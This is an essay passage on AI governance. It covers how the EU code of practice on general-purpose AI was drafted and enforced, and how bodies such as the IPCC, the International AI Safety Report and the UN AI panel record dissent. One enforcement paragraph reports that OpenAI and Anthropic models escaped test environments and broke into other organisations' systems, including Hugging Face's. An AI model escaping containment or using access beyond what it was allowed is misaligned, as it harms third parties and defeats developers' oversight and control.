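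Being able to decline a chapter did not stop companies from weakening the text during drafting. Copyright was the most contested subject, and companies won looser wording on it in March. Presumably they preferred a weak chapter they could sign, since signing makes it easier to show compliance with the Act.

### What the law contributed

The rule on incidents best shows what came from the law and what came from the drafters. Lawmakers had already required developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". That established who had to act, what they had to do and who would check, but companies and regulators could have argued for years about which delays were undue. The chairs replaced the phrase with deadlines in days. They borrowed most of these from another part of the Act, which sets limits of two, ten and 15 days for incidents with high-risk AI systems, such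 as those that screen job applicants. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart there.

The law also gave companies reasons to sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign the code must prove by other means that it complies with the law, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more demands for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

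Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed both this code and the Paris Call, accepting firm terms on outside testing in the code and loose ones in the Call. The cost of testing is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the loose wording in Paris. The two texts differ in both drafting and legal backing, so comparing them cannot show which mattered more.

Drafting probably affects how specific an agreement is, whether or not the agreement is binding, since the Council of Europe's binding treaty is vague about companies while the non-binding Paris Principles contain many firm provisions. But the EU's chairs could probably resist companies' demands more easily because a company that rejected the code would still be subject to the AI Act.

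### The first enforcement cases

Companies faced little pressure during the code's first year. The Commission could not yet enforce the rules, and it promised to treat signatories that had not implemented everything as acting in good faith. It first suggested this grace period in private meetings with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*.

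The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that the Office expected companies to have their documents ready and to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way.

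The hardest cases so far involve two full signatories. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments that they cannot escape. Signatories have promised to isolate their models in this way, so the AI Office can compare what happened with a specific promise.

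In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both breaches happened during tests. The code's signatories agreed to manage risks during development as well as after release, but the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act. If the exemption applies, a company could break a precise promise in the code without being fined. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

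These cases are weak evidence of whether the other signatories report on time or hire good evaluators, because most of the relevant information goes to the AI Office in confidence. The Office's capacity therefore matters a great deal. Its safety team is small, with 40 of the Office's 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

### Burden, discretion and ageing numbers

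Industry groups object that the code requires too much. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a trade association's statement from the day the final text appeared, called the code a "disproportionate burden". Heiber and Torres (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, had complained that the first draft went beyond the Act and would burden American companies most.

The chairs did allow smaller companies to write shorter reports, and they required less testing for models similar to ones already judged safe. Nemitz and Oueslati also argue that companies often call a rule impossible and then comply with it, as Google did when Europeans gained the right to have search results about them removed. Google also cast doubt on signing the code before it signed. Its signature suggests that a large developer can bear the burden, but not that the burden is proportionate, because refusing to sign would also have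 meant extra work.

Other critics think the code leaves companies too much freedom. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that developers keep significant discretion over how they interpret their duties. The best example is the risk tiers, which companies set themselves. A company could set its tiers too high to matter, as it could with the thresholds in voluntary safety frameworks, but under the code it has to justify them to the AI Office, which can test the model itself. How much this helps depends on whether the office is willing to reject a company's tiers.

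The objection that fixed numbers will age applies most strongly to the Act's compute threshold. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that had needed 10²⁵, but the Act would no longer presume it was risky. The Commission can respond by designating that model individually or changing the threshold, without asking lawmakers to rewrite the Act.

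The attacker budget specified in the code itself may become outdated sooner. Companies must protect their models against outside attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. As AI makes hacking cheaper, a group with that budget will be able to do much more than the drafters assumed.

The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, which gives it a chance to correct such figures. But an updated version will not bind existing signatories automatically. The Commission will invite them to sign again, so companies can again ask for looser terms. They can also withdraw at any time.

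## Ways of putting disagreement on record

Signing only part of a text, as xAI did with the EU's code, is one way to disagree openly. Diplomats and expert groups have other ways to do so without making a sentence vaguer until nobody objects. These methods can keep a text specific for the parties that accept it, but they have drawbacks for the dissenter, which affect who uses them.

### What each tool costs the dissenter

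| Tool | What the dissenter does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | Joins a treaty but declares that it will not apply a certain provision, or only part of it | Other parties can object, and some treaties forbid reservations |
| Explanation of position | Lets a text pass by consensus, then states for the meeting record how it interprets a passage or why it dislikes it | Little, since few people read the record |
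| Dissenting footnote | Puts its objection in the text, next to the passage | Every reader sees who stood apart, if the note gives names |
| Chair's summary | Refuses to agree, so the chair describes the discussion on their own authority | Often little for the dissenter, but the majority loses an agreed text |
| Minority report | Publishes a separate statement with its own reasons | Time, staff and an open break with the group |

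The easiest way for a government to register disagreement is to make a statement for the record, as Turkey did in Geneva when it said that "must" created no new duties. Reservations are more conspicuous. The Council of Europe's AI convention allows only one reservation, for federal states. Its negotiators could have written a strict clause on companies and let governments make reservations to it, but the United States had already refused to ask publicly for an exemption.

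The G20's condemnation of the war in Ukraine stayed in a text that recorded disagreement in a footnote, but not in a later one that all members accepted. At the Bali summit in November 2022, leaders wrote that "most members" strongly condemned the war and that there were other views. Russia and China refused to repeat this at a finance ministers' meeting in Bengaluru three months later. As chair, India issued a summary that kept the paragraphs on the war and added a footnote naming the two countries that had not agreed. In September 2023, all members agreed on a declaration in New Delhi that no longer contained the condemnation.

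### The EU's missing red lines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that only four of them were experts in ethics, while 23 came from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM. Counting members from lobbying associations, industry made up half the group.

One of the four, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was given the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. He shared the job with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and using AI systems that operate in disguise.

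Industry members then pushed to remove the term. The guidelines that the Commission published in April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". The experts instead wrote about "concerns" and about "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document. An outsider can check whether a company has broken a ban on scoring citizens, but a company that only has to weigh a tension can go ahead as long as it documents how it did so.

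Metzinger objected before the guidelines came out. In slides for an event at the European Parliament that March, Metzinger (2019) wrote that there were no non-negotiable red lines "any more" and that industry dominated the guidelines. After publication, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud" in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He also thought they were the best text in the world on the subject. Häggström (2019), who had helped him draft passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

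Another member, Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, agreed that industry had too much weight. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

The group could have kept the red lines by presenting them as advice to lawmakers, or as the view of the members who supported them. Either approach could have met the reasonable objection that the guidelines were voluntary and that an appointed group had little standing to declare anything non-negotiable.

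The group handled another disputed passage in a similar way. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or independent of humans. They considered these unlikely but thought the group should not ignore them. Klöver and Fanta report that the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The group replaced it with a footnote saying that "some of us" saw such long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic".

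The footnote is a poor minority report because it gives no names, numbers or reasons, but it does show that the experts disagreed and roughly about what. For the red lines, by contrast, readers had to find Metzinger's article or an interview to learn what he and Bergmann had proposed.

Some of the deleted ideas later became law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans harmful social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. Metzinger's protests may have helped, but lawmakers had many other reasons to act. He and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, were still criticising the Commission in 2020, when they complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that it had failed to listen to its own experts.

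### Line by line at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, gives governments much more control over its short summaries for policymakers, its most widely read texts, than over its full reports, which can run to thousands of pages. Governments "accept" the chapters of a full report without going through them line by line (IPCC, 2024), but they approve the summary sentence by sentence, and by consensus. Apart from minor edits, the authors can then change the chapters only to make them consistent with the summary, and they must identify those changes in writing.

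Before the approval session, scientists revise their draft in response to thousands of comments from around the world. Climate scientist Katharine Mach says in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* that the session lasts about a week and often runs through the night at the end.

Mach and her colleagues found that review and approval by governments usually made the summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent reports. But politically sensitive passages shrank when governments could not agree on them. In 2014, for example, the draft summary on cutting emissions included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, and governments removed them. The figures remained in the full report, but not in the part that ministers were likely to read.

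Governments also weakened the summary of the 2023 synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* names the United States, China and Saudi Arabia among those that succeeded. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* describes efforts to cut references to the environmental costs of fossil fuels and meat, and to add support for carbon capture. More generally, governments intervene more when their economies depend heavily on carbon emissions.

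Outsiders know who asked for some of these changes because the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service, is allowed to observe the sessions. Its reports partly make up for the lack of a minority report, but someone who reads only the summary will not see them.

The main argument for line-by-line approval is that it commits governments to the result. According to *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), the process makes governments active participants and gives them ownership of the summaries. A government that has approved a sentence about the causes of warming will find it awkward to dispute that sentence in later climate talks.

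### The chair's last word

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley Park, but its writers decide the wording. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments comments on drafts. The chair, Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the secretariat try to reach consensus with the panel. If they fail, Bengio decides, so no government can delete a sentence. Panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers must also explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree.

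The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) reported in its summary that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. It attributed many disagreements about risk to different expectations of how fast AI would improve and how society would respond. This is more useful than a sentence such as "the future is uncertain", because readers can see which assumptions to examine.

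The interim edition has a separate page headed "Differing views" with two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He found the tone "excessively negative" and thought this could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education and democracy, and called the omission of human rights assessments significant. The other 31 nominees added no notes. Seoighe's objections take up less than a page, and the writers did not have to soften their findings to satisfy him.

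Neither of the next two editions lists a "Differing views" page in its table of contents. In the 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the contributors acknowledged that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", as they had in 2024. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used new scenarios and forecasts to present a range of outcomes by 2030, from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration. Such a range does not show which adviser rejects which finding.

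The 2026 writers also promised to incorporate reviewers' comments "where appropriate". This hedge is useful because it helps protect the writers from the governments and companies that review their drafts.

Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition names the same countries except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether American officials disliked the findings or were simply withdrawing from international projects.

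Under the IPCC's rule, the United States could have held up the summary until the others changed it. Bengio's team kept its wording but lost the backing of the country where most leading AI developers are based. Refusing to sign is also less informative than dissenting as Seoighe did, since other governments could have learned from a note in an appendix which findings the Americans disputed, if any.

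### The UN panel's "broad consensus"

The UN's scientific panel on AI has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreements, but governments did not specify how. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and "adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency". Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence.

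The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, must therefore work out its rules of procedure with up to three vice-chairs. Vague wording probably gave the experts more freedom here, because governments had not reserved the right to approve what they write. The UN also says the panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed more explicit rules. Reports would note dissenting opinions, and an advisory council could change the wording by a two-thirds vote. The council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by the same majority. This would stop a single member from blocking a finding, though a two-thirds majority could still remove one it disliked.

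The panel's first output, the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared in July 2026. The panel's members describe it as a "broad consensus", add that nobody is expected to endorse every point, and affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). This disclaimer protects each member from blame for any particular sentence, but readers can't tell from it which sentences were disputed. The executive summary discusses gaps in the evidence but, unlike the interim AI safety report, does not contrast the views of different groups of experts.

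In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel for smoothing over disagreement. They asked it to publish its threshold for consensus and its rules for handling minority positions, and to present competing views with the basis for each. Virginia Dignum had herself reportedly threatened to leave the EU group over the section on long-term risks. That is compatible with her later position, since she could refuse to endorse a section and still want readers to see the competing views. A named minority report might have satisfied both her and Metzinger in 2019.

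The panel had only four months between its first meeting and the preliminary report, which is a fair excuse for leaving some procedures unsettled. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (UN, 2026). Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, says the next annual report will inform the second UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

### What one dissenter does to a group

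In Solomon Asch's best-known experiments, from the 1950s, a participant judged the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. People make such mistakes less than 1% of the time when they are alone, but Asch's participants went along with the majority in about 37% of their answers. When one actor gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. Their errors also fell, to 9%, when the dissenting actor's answer was even further from the truth than the majority's.

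Even a dissenter who is wrong can therefore make it easier for others to speak up. At a summit, one government's footnote could encourage others either to defend a firm clause or to reject it.

Dissent can also improve what a group decides. In a 2006 study by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. The researchers divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even when none of them had initially preferred the best candidate, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively.

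These results support letting experts argue before they write a report. They are weaker evidence for publishing the disagreement afterwards, because the experiments tested dissent during discussion. The participants also had no voters or ministers to answer to, and the questions had correct answers. Governments negotiating over who should pay for AI testing have conflicting interests, which more discussion may not resolve.

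### The risks of publishing dissent

A published dissent can weaken a text's authority. If a scientific report has ten objections in an appendix, a minister who dislikes its findings can quote the objections and ignore the rest. This matters more for a report meant to settle facts than for a list of promises. Stating the strength of the evidence on each side helps readers distinguish one nominee's complaint about tone from a dispute among scientists.

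Recorded dissent can also give cover to governments that want to block an agreement. Suppose a declaration contained this paragraph:

> Each signatory state will have its AI safety institute test every frontier model developed on its territory before release. States A and B do not accept this paragraph.

This is clearer than a promise from everyone to support testing "where appropriate", because it names who must act, what they must do and who is exempt. But the footnote only replaces A and B's veto with an exemption, so the trade-off between depth and breadth remains, especially if most of the developers are based there.

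The wording of a footnote also matters because a government can use one to avoid a difficult negotiation. Requiring a dissenter to give its name, the words it rejects and its reasons would make this less comfortable, and would help outsiders tell a government that objects to one deadline from one that opposes testing altogether. When a consensus rule forces a majority to accept a weaker text, as happened in Geneva, the majority could also use a footnote to publish the wording it had supported.

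Naming dissenters also exposes delegates to personal risk. They may anger a minister or an employer by recording an objection, or have to explain at home why they accepted an unpopular clause if they don't. Anonymous notes such as the EU group's "some of us" reduce this risk and suit individual experts. They suit governments less well, because if an anonymous government rejects a duty, nobody can tell which governments have accepted it.
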